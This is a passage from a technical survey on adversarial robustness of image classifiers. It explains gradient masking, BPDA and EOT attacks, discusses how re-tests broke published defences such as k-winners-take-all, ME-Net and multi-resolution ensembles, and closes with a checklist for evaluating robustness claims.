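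$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are independent draws of the random transformation. At each step, the attacker draws $n$ transformations, computes a gradient through each, averages the gradients, and takes one PGD step. The next step uses new draws, so the attack doesn't overfit to a fixed set.

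Averaging helps because the mean of $n$ independent draws has its noise reduced by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose one gradient entry has a mean of 0.1 and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.3. A single draw gives the correct sign 63% of the time, an average of 10 draws 85%, and an average of 40 draws 98%. For stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in every layer, Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws gave useful gradients.

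Expectation over transformation (EOT) is justified if randomness makes the gradient unhelpful and the attacker averages over that randomness at every step. Mixup inference is a defence that classifies random blends of the input with other images. In its original evaluation, the attack averaged several finished adversarial examples and left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead put the blending inside the attack, averaging over as many blends as the defence uses. After 50 steps, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without the defence.

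Averaging doesn't help, though, if the attack optimizes an unsuitable objective. One detector for a wide ResNet rejects images whose logits change too much when it adds noise. Its designers attacked it with PGD and EOT, and claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. But PGD with the usual loss produces very confident predictions, which also trigger the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for changes that make an image's logits match those of an unmodified image from another class. When they added EOT to this objective, every adversarial example fooled the classifier and none triggered the detector.

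### The 2018 re-test

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They covered all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six completely and one partially, each under the threat model in the original paper.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
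|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Normalised ℓ2, 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Normalised ℓ2, 0.005 | 55% |
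| Adversarial training (Mądry) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 15% |

The two defences without obfuscated gradients, in the last two rows, both use a form of adversarial training.

For thermometer encoding, BPDA's substitute for each digit was a ramp that starts to rise where the digit switches from 0 to 1. BPDA reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from the claimed 80% to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training without the encoding. Training against a weak attack had not protected the network from a stronger one. The original paper's results already suggested that its white-box attack was weak. Adversarial examples made on another model reduced accuracy to 67%, below the claimed 80%, although an attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who does not.

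EOT reduced accuracy under random resizing to 0%, even when an image counted as misclassified only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9% once BPDA replaced the whole cleaning procedure with the identity function. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

Defense-GAN also replaces each image, using the closest output $G(z)$ of a generative network $G$. A perfect version would leave an image of the form $G(z)$ unchanged, so the attacker can search over $z$ without differentiating through the replacement step. This method, called reparameterisation, produced adversarial examples that would defeat a perfect Defense-GAN. The actual defence finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors happened to make the attack fail. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of the images.

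The method in the second row is a detector, and its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defence. It failed to detect high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

### Networks that learn to mask their gradients

Masking does not require a special component. A network can also learn it in training, if the training attack is weak enough to give useless gradients an advantage. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared ResNet-18s and WideResNet-28s on CIFAR-10, some trained by simple methods and others taken from published defences. These are some of the results, with attacks at 8/255:

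| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM examples, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clipped weight gradients | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |

In the second row, accuracy is higher under FGSM than on unmodified images, as it was for Mądry and colleagues' wide network. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In the networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so a single long step overshot the peak. PGD takes shorter steps and still finds errors for every image in the second row.

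The last row is a published defence on which PGD also overestimates robustness. Its true robust accuracy is at most 39%, but its accuracy was 73.5% under PGD and 73.0% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Even with no limit on how much it could change the images, PGD failed on 4% of them, although an attacker with that freedom could turn every image plain grey. The network may well be partly robust and also mask its gradients. Gomes argues from such cases that masking is a matter of degree.

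### Thirteen defences already tested by their designers

After 2018 most designers began to test their defences with an adaptive attack, meaning one built for that particular defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, at least ten of which had already undergone some adaptive evaluation, and found all thirteen less robust than claimed. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

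These are six of the results on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Earlier result | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
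| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

Three of the six defences kept considerable robust accuracy, so a successful re-test does not always mean that a defence has no robustness. The last defence still did worse than ordinary PGD adversarial training. Its designers had made a subtler mistake than the others, using a loss function that could increase without bringing the input any closer to being misclassified.

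Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. The defences' designers had often copied an adaptive attack on an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. A simpler attack with a suitable loss usually worked better.

### Case 1: k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues designed k-winners-take-all, published in 2020, solely to mask gradients. It replaces each ReLU layer with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, the values $(0.9, 0.51, 0.50, 0.1)$ become $(0.9, 0.51, 0, 0)$. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.52, the output jumps to $(0.9, 0, 0.52, 0)$. In a deep network, many such jumps occur very close to every image.

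The designers claimed that a ResNet-18 keeping a tenth of the values in each layer had 13.1% robust accuracy with standard training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They ran PGD for 20 to 40 steps, without restarting it from new points. They also tried a transfer attack, making adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the network, and considered this the strongest attack that doesn't use the target's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues object that two independently trained copies can differ greatly internally, and that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time.

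They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction and saw plateaus separated by jumps, even for changes below 0.1%. The gradient contains information only about the plateau on which the image lies, not about the next one.

The solution was to measure the slope over a wider region. The researchers describe this as a finite-difference attack, although the formula they print averages gradients instead. The usual finite-difference estimate is

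$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j$$

where each $\delta_j$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the loss tends to be higher on the side of $\delta_j$ than on the opposite side, the estimate moves towards $\delta_j$. The individual jumps largely cancel out. With $M = 20{,}000$, $\sigma = 8/255$ and 100 steps, which is two million evaluations per image, the attack left 0% accuracy on the first network and 0.16% on the second.

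Adversarial training alone would have given a ResNet-18 more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding k-winners-take-all made the network much less robust. This is probably because the attack used in training also failed to find strong adversarial examples.

RobustBench lists a different network with this defence, a DenseNet-121 with 79.28% clean accuracy. AutoAttack lowers its robust accuracy to 18.50%. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack lower it to 7.40%. The 0.16% is for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, so neither figure contradicts it. But the drop from 18.50% to 7.40% means a single standard run of AutoAttack also overestimated this defence's robustness.

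### Case 2: ME-Net

ME-Net is randomised and non-differentiable. It deletes a large share of the pixels at random, fills the gaps with a mathematical reconstruction, and classifies the result with a ResNet-18 trained on images processed this way. Its designers tested it with PGD, using BPDA to treat the whole preprocessing step as the identity function. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack with 200 steps and obtained similar results, with 35% accuracy under standard training and 50% under adversarial training.

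The designers had dealt with the missing derivative but not the randomness. They had restarted the attack many times, which doesn't help if each step follows the gradient for only one pattern of deleted pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 patterns at every step lowered the two accuracies to 15% and 32%.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether BPDA was justified here. The reconstruction left most of the gaps in the image, so the prepared image did not closely resemble the original. They tried a more faithful version of the attack that differentiated through the deletion and used BPDA only for the reconstruction, but it worked slightly less well.

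They also attacked the ResNet-18 without any preparation step and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on incomplete images had apparently made the network itself slightly robust. So the 15% accuracy left after the final attack probably reflects mostly real robustness, while most of the original 35% remained only because the attack ignored the randomness.

### Residual networks that fell to almost zero

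Three residual networks near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table have ordinary layers and no random component, yet AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all three to below 0.3%.

The first is a ResNet-110 trained with the method from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019). The loss pulls the internal features of each class towards a common centre and pushes different classes apart, at several depths in the network. No attack could turn one class into another if their features stayed separate under every allowed change to an image, but training enforces this separation only at the images it uses, including any adversarial examples made along the way.

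Mustafa and colleagues claimed 46.7% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.03. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 0.28%. The network listed there may come from a different training run, because its clean accuracy of 89.16% doesn't match any of the CIFAR-10 models in the original results.

They had checked for gradient masking and found that iterative attacks were stronger than FGSM, white-box attacks were stronger than transfer attacks, and larger budgets did more damage. However, PGD took only ten steps of size $\varepsilon/10$, which together move a pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, half the width of its allowed range. From a random start, a pixel that moved in the right direction at every step would end up, on average, only $0.75\varepsilon$ from its original value. The transfer attack came from a VGG-19, a very different network, and left 88.8% accuracy, so the white-box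 attack could easily look stronger.

Tests of the ensemble-diversity defence show how much such settings can matter. Its designers attacked a group of ResNet-20s with the same ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty steps brought it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three repetitions to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues reached 0% with repeated runs of a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards it. A short attack is therefore the most likely reason for Mustafa and colleagues' high figure, but the RobustBench result does not isolate the cause.

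The second network is a WideResNet-34-10 from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019). Robust networks often have input gradients that look like a faint version of the image. The method trains the network directly to have such gradients, on the theory that this should improve robustness. On RobustBench, the network has 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy.

Its published robust accuracy was 15.5%. In Croce and Hein's results, where the defence is listed as Chan, Auto-PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss already reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so the network's gradients were useful enough and the original attack had used them poorly. Square Attack found far fewer errors than Auto-PGD, so a designer who compared only those two types of attack would have seen no sign of masking. The result also weakens an argument that Tramèr and colleagues make about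 another defence, that gradients which make sense to a person suggest real robustness, because a network can learn to produce such gradients without being robust.

The third network, a WideResNet-28-10 called ClusTR, uses clustering in training. It has 91.03% clean accuracy, but AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image the network had classified correctly. The leaderboard gives only this total, so it doesn't show whether the original test used a weak attack or masked gradients made the attack fail.

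### What the choice of defences allows one to conclude

The defences in these re-tests were not chosen to be representative, so the results do not show that nearly all defences fail. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, and they did not drop any after seeing the results. But they had chosen defences that illustrated different ideas, and took only one where they expected several to fail in the same way. Gomes chose published defences partly by comparing their reported accuracy with their score under AutoAttack, which makes cases of masking easier to find.

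The selection can also err in the other direction, because RobustBench's entry rules keep out many of the designs most likely to involve masking.

The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample because it covered every eligible paper at one conference. Its figure of seven in nine is 78%, but even if those papers had been a random sample of all defences, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 97%. Practices have also changed since then.

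A selected set of defences is better evidence about testing methods. A few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the idea that the designers' own adaptive evaluation is sufficient, and the 2020 study provided at least ten.

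## Recent defended residual networks that were tested again

Some defences published since 2021 turned out to be much less robust than their first tests suggested, even though designers can now run AutoAttack and know about BPDA and EOT. Two of these defences, both built on residual networks, show how this happens.

### A ResNet-152 that looks at four resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure would have beaten the leading network on RobustBench by five points. They modified a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet in three ways.

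The first is the input, which the defence expands from three channels to 12. It shrinks each 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges these versions back to full size, and stacks them with the original. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

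The second is a separate linear classifier on each intermediate layer. When the researchers attacked only the network's final prediction, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on early layers did not change the predictions from late layers either. If the layers' classifiers vote on the class, an attacker must therefore change many of their predictions at once.

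The third is the voting rule, CrossMax. If the network simply averaged the logits, one fooled but very confident layer could outvote all the others. CrossMax limits its influence:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's largest logit.
2. For each class, subtract the largest value that any layer now gives it.
3. Score each class by its third-highest value among the layers, and predict the class with the highest score.

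Here is an example with only three layers, so step 3 uses the second-highest value:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 7.7 |
| CrossMax score | 0 | −2 | −3 |

Averaging predicts a car, while CrossMax predicts a dog. As a side effect, CrossMax makes each class's score depend on only two layers, the ones with its highest and third-highest values. A small change to the image can alter which layers these are, and the gradient then jumps.

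### Why readable gradients persuaded people

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and took 400 gradient steps towards a chosen class, which produced a recognisable picture of that class. The same procedure on an ordinary ResNet-152 gives patterns that look like noise. When they allowed changes of up to 128/255, attacks turned a pear into two apples and a white cloud into a snowy mountain. Their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" is that a model is robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

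Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) later re-tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and considered these pictures perhaps the most convincing evidence for it. The pictures suggested that an attacker could follow the gradients successfully, which seemed to rule out masking. Robust networks also often have gradients like these.

Neither reason is sufficient. The network trained with Jacobian regularisation had readable gradients but almost no robustness. The pictures came from long runs with very large changes, over which the errors of individual steps can average out. This is much harder in an attack with a budget of 8/255.

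The original results should also have been treated with more caution. The 72% was measured on 128 test images, so its standard error is about four points. It also seems to be the accuracy when the network classified the attacked images again with fresh random noise. The same models scored 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100 by AutoAttack's own count, and the CIFAR-100 figure is below the leading network's 42.67%. Classifying the images again is defensible for a random classifier, but it makes comparison with deterministic networks less direct.

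### The attack, step by step

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code and got results similar to the original ones. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of sharp spikes. Holding the random choices fixed made the surface much smoother but left a substantial local minimum. Averaging over many random choices left only small spikes. They also planted adversarial examples that a competent attack should find, and the original attack passed this test only 60% of the time.

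Their own attack combined known methods. These are the accuracies on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over ten runs:

| Attack, budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% |
| With further changes, after a correction | 11.3% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because the larger number of steps helped it cope with the randomness.

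The largest single drop came from removing CrossMax during the attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the average of the layers' logits, made adversarial examples for this simpler network, and tested them on the complete defence. The simpler network was easy to fool, either because CrossMax had provided the robustness or because it had only hidden the gradients. If CrossMax had provided the robustness, the examples should have failed against the complete defence, but many succeeded.

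To check for gradient masking, Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average. In a version with light adversarial training on CIFAR-100, this reduced accuracy under attack from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But the averaged version kept all the random changes to the input, which also hide gradients, and they did not test the adversarial examples generated against it on the complete defence.

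Averaging gradients over the random choices gained the attack another five points. The later steps started from the transferred examples and continued the attack on the real defence. CrossMax still distorts the gradients, but an image that is almost misclassified needs only a small further change.

### An error in the first re-test

The first version of the re-test reported much lower final accuracies, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. These figures were wrong because the attack had exceeded its budget.

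The code ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round it projected the change correctly, so that no pixel moved by more than 8/255. But each new round used the previous round's output as its starting image, and measured the 8/255 from there instead of from the original. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and measured the total change:

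| Round | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 |
| 2 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 30.5/255 |

After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, which overwhelms the picture. Fort found the error when his own attack, which tracked the size of the change, failed to reproduce the published result. Jie Zhang confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior researcher in the group, acknowledged it publicly two days later.

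The group published a corrected version in February 2025. Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who had independently described a similar attack, had joined the team. The values for the steps up to EOT didn't change, but the final CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 3.5% to 11.3%. Random guessing gives 10%, and the standard error with only 100 images is about three points, so the result doesn't establish that any robustness remains.

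Fort maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version with classifiers on all 54 layers. This version may well be better than the one that Zhang and colleagues attacked, but Fort's figure is still less than half of the original 48%, and it is only an upper bound.

He also suggests that some successful attacks shouldn't count as errors. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the network now classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Most people, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the network. The objection has some merit, since Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar problem with about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. But two images and a short list of classes are not enough to establish how often it applies here.

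### A front end that hardly changes the image

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser consists of convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLUs, with a skip connection from its input to its output, so it is differentiable in the same sense as any ResNet. The defence uses neither CrossMax nor random noise, which are obvious possible causes of gradient masking.

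They trained the front end on PGD examples while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. They used a very small learning rate, about $10^{-6}$, and at most one pass through the data, whereas serious adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens of passes. The method worked on every classifier they tried, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and clean accuracy barely changed.

These are results for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The last two rows are for random ensembles, in which one of three networks, chosen at random, answers each query:

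| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Square | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | – |
| With front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Three ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | – | 76% | – |
| Three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 3% |

For the single network, the AutoAttack column covers only the gradient attacks. For the ensemble, it covers gradient attacks with EOT followed by Square.

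PGD caused almost no errors with 50 steps and five restarts, while BPDA fooled the network on every image in ten steps. FAB, which its designers had presented as resistant to gradient masking, was among the attacks that left accuracy at 75%.

### Why the front end can be bypassed

Write the front end as $f(x) = x + r(x)$, where the skip connection carries $x$ and the convolutions compute a small correction $r(x)$. The classifier $h$ had never seen the front end's output before, yet its clean accuracy did not suffer, which suggests that $r(x)$ is small. An adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ made for the classifier alone therefore passes through the front end nearly unchanged:

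$$h(f(\tilde{x})) \approx h(\tilde{x})$$

If the classifier $h$ misclassifies $\tilde{x}$ by a reasonable margin, the complete defence does too. Boytsov and colleagues used this fact in two attacks. In their transfer attack, they made adversarial examples on the classifier and submitted them to the complete defence. In their version of BPDA, they used the classifier's gradient at $x$ and left out the front end's Jacobian.

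That Jacobian is $I + J_r(x)$, where $J_r$ is the Jacobian of the correction. A small correction can have a large derivative if it changes rapidly. Take a single pixel and

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(5000x)$$

This function moves the pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. Its slope is $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, which varies between −4 and 6. The slope is negative for about 44% of pixel values, and there an attacker who followed it would move the pixel in the wrong direction. The trained front end may hide its gradients in another way, but the example shows that a function can leave an image almost unchanged and still greatly change the gradient.

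As in every residual block, the skip connection contributes the identity term $I$ to the block's Jacobian. The other path can still add a larger, misleading term, so an attacker may face masked gradients despite the skip connection.

### How random ensembles defeated the gradient-free checks

On a single network, Square lowered accuracy to 1% with or without the front end, which exposed the gradient masking. The full AutoAttack includes Square, so it would have shown that the network was not robust.

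Boytsov and colleagues then built the random ensembles. Square now left 74% of the images correctly classified, and a version of PGD that estimates gradients from differences in the loss left 64%. Both attacks probably did so badly because they compare the loss before and after a trial change. If each query goes to one of three networks at random, the two queries go to different networks two thirds of the time, and the difference between the networks can easily hide the effect of the change.

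Randomness alone did not stop PGD. Even without averaging, the attack reduced the accuracy of the ensemble without front ends to 2%, because the three networks had the same architecture and one adversarial example usually fooled them all. The front ends stopped gradient attacks and the random choice stopped gradient-free ones, so the combination resisted both.

The largest error appeared when they used classifiers with some adversarial training. An ensemble trained with a budget of 2/255 had 94.4% clean accuracy and 90.8% accuracy under their extended AutoAttack at 8/255. The transfer attack lowered the latter to 18.2%. Taken at face value, the 90.8% figure would have put the ensemble 17 points ahead of the best network on RobustBench.

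A user could easily make this mistake, because when AutoAttack detects a randomized model, it prints a warning that recommends its "rand" version. That version averages gradients over 20 random draws but leaves out Square, so it has no gradient-free attack. Boytsov and colleagues added Square themselves, but this was still not enough.

AutoAttack can be effective against random ensembles whose gradients are useful. Boytsov and colleagues combined an adversarially trained ResNet-152, a WideResNet-28-10 and a vision transformer, without front ends. When PGD attacked the networks one at a time, their average accuracy was 30%, 47% and 52% for three training budgets. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to 29%, 42% and 47%, while plain PGD left it at about 65% for all three budgets.

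### Stable neural ODEs

A residual block adds $F(x)$ to its input in one step. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) replaces a stack of such blocks with continuous movement:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = F(z(t))$$

The block's input is $z(0)$ and its output is $z(T)$. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Kang, Ding and colleagues wanted the movement from $z(0)$ to $z(T)$ to cancel an attacker's changes. An equilibrium is a point where $F(z) = 0$. If all eigenvalues of $F$'s Jacobian at that point have negative real parts, nearby points move towards it. For example, with a single eigenvalue of −1 and $T = 5$, a small deviation shrinks to $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its original size.

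The defense adds training constraints that push the image features towards stable points, and it fixes the last layer so that the classes lie as far apart as possible. The guarantee holds only for features close to a stable point. An ordinary network computes those features from the pixels, and it may enlarge an attacker's change enough to move the features outside the stable region. The contraction towards stable points also shrinks the gradient during backpropagation, so an attack can fail because the gradient is too small rather than because the network is robust.

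One of their own experiments gave reason for caution, because fixing the last layer of an ordinary neural ODE helped much less against PGD than against FGSM. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 12.9% to 47.6% under FGSM, but only from 7.8% to 14.7% under PGD. On MNIST, the gain was 21 points under FGSM and practically zero under PGD. The likely problem is obfuscated gradients, which *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) had already suggested.

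### Small additions to networks that were already robust

For the leaderboard, the stable neural ODE sits on top of an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. MeanSparse also modifies a robust network, by making its features sparser after training. RobustBench lists all of these networks with and without the addition, which allows a direct comparison:

| Addition and base network | Base network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best attack |
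|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, each added defense seemed to make the base network more robust, but under stronger attacks each modified network scored below the base network alone. For the neural ODE, adding adversarial examples made on the base network was enough to show this. For MeanSparse, the attackers used Auto-PGD with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

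The three modified networks kept 64% to 73% accuracy, far more than the other broken defences, because adversarial training had given their base networks real robustness. The additions did not destroy this robustness, but there is no sign that they increased it. The modified networks scored 0.6 to 2.4 points lower than their base networks, but they also faced more kinds of attack, so the differences are too small to say with confidence that the additions did harm.

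### Compression that kept part of its accuracy

Compressing and restoring an image before classification might remove an attacker's small changes. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this on ImageNet with several compression models in front of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They concluded that the important property is realism, or how closely the restored images resemble natural photographs. For instance, a realistic model may replace the exact texture of a tree's leaves with a plausible new one.

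These are the ResNet-50 results at 4/255 after ten steps of PGD. The attacks differ in how they compute the gradient of the compression model:

| Compression model | No attack | True gradient | Identity function | Trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

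Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD through the real model had no effect, and in a longer test the attack did about as badly with random numbers in place of the gradient. The identity function was a good substitute for the compression because Hyperprior restores images almost exactly. A neural network trained to imitate the compression worked even better, reducing accuracy to 1%.

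For the other three models, the true gradients gave the strongest attack, so hidden gradients cannot explain most of their accuracy. The identity function worked badly, presumably because these models change the image much more. Changing the image more also reduces clean accuracy, which was 17 points lower with high-realism CRDR than with Hyperprior.

Ten steps were far too few, however. Räber and colleagues repeated the attack on high-realism CRDR with 5,000 images and more steps:

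| PGD steps | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% |

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy had nearly stopped falling after 400 steps. The low-realism version was still 7.7% accurate at that point. Its clean accuracy was also lower, but even relative to that, it kept only 17% of its correct classifications, compared with 31% for the realistic version. So realism seems to make the attack harder.

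It is less clear that the remaining 19% is genuine robustness. Räber and colleagues argue that it is, because the defence fails at large budgets, where a defence with masked gradients should still look robust. But partial masking can slow down an attack at small budgets and still let it succeed at large ones. Räber and colleagues also found that the loss varied about six times as much around an attacked image with CRDR as without it, at either level of realism. They used the cross-entropy loss for every attack aimed at the classifier, although attacks with other losses sometimes find many more errors.

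The defence has little practical value. Against the ten-step attack, its accuracy at 4/255 was slightly higher than the 33.2% reported for an adversarially trained network in the same comparison, but the longer attack reduced the defence's accuracy by almost half. Adding CRDR to 11 leading robust classifiers from RobustBench lowered the accuracy of every one.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, may give more realistic reconstructions, but they are much harder to test. One such defence took over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. In a small trial by Räber and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 reduced the diffusion defence's accuracy to around 20%. Few researchers can run hundreds of attack steps on thousands of images at that speed, so published results for diffusion defences probably rest on weaker attacks.

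### How often AutoAttack misses

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, only four of the 99 entries have a best known robust accuracy more than one point below AutoAttack's figure: the stable neural ODE, the two versions of MeanSparse, and the k-winners-take-all network from 2020. The gap is at most 0.4 points for the other 95. All four networks contain an unusual component, while most of the others are ordinary networks with adversarial training.

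This record makes AutoAttack look more reliable than it is for new defences. For many entries, the two figures agree because nobody has reported a stronger attack. The table also excludes randomized models, on which AutoAttack made its largest errors. It overestimated the robustness of *Ensemble everything everywhere* by about 50 points and that of the ensemble with front ends by more than 70.

In nearly all these cases, the successful attacker followed the gradient of a simpler network: one that averaged its layers, the classifier without its front end, or the robust network before a component was added. A defence built around an ordinary classifier usually already contains such a network. High-realism CRDR was the exception, because its simpler substitutes gave weaker attacks than the real gradient. Finding a better substitute, or showing that none exists, would help show how much of its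 remaining accuracy is real.

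## How to test a claim of robustness

A mistake in a robustness test usually makes the defence look more robust than it is. An attack with a bug finds fewer adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy rises and the designers have little reason to look for the bug. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected the mistakes they had seen into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warned against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, and one of the strongest defences of the time, by Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all. Most of their advice still applies, and later researchers have mainly added ways to test the attack itself.

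### From a claim to an adaptive attack

1. **State the threat model.** Nobody can refute a claim of robustness that leaves open what the attacker knows, wants and may change. The attacker should know the whole defence. Carlini and colleagues allow a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify. A fixed random vector added to the network's outputs does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected outputs from the observed ones. The threat model also binds the attacker, so adversarial examples outside the budget do not refute the claim.

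2. **Attack the whole defended system.** This includes any preprocessing, detector or voting rule, with every layer in the mode in which people will use it. The designers of one 2021 defence left batch normalisation updating its statistics during the attack, so they attacked a different network from the one they were defending. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. Robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

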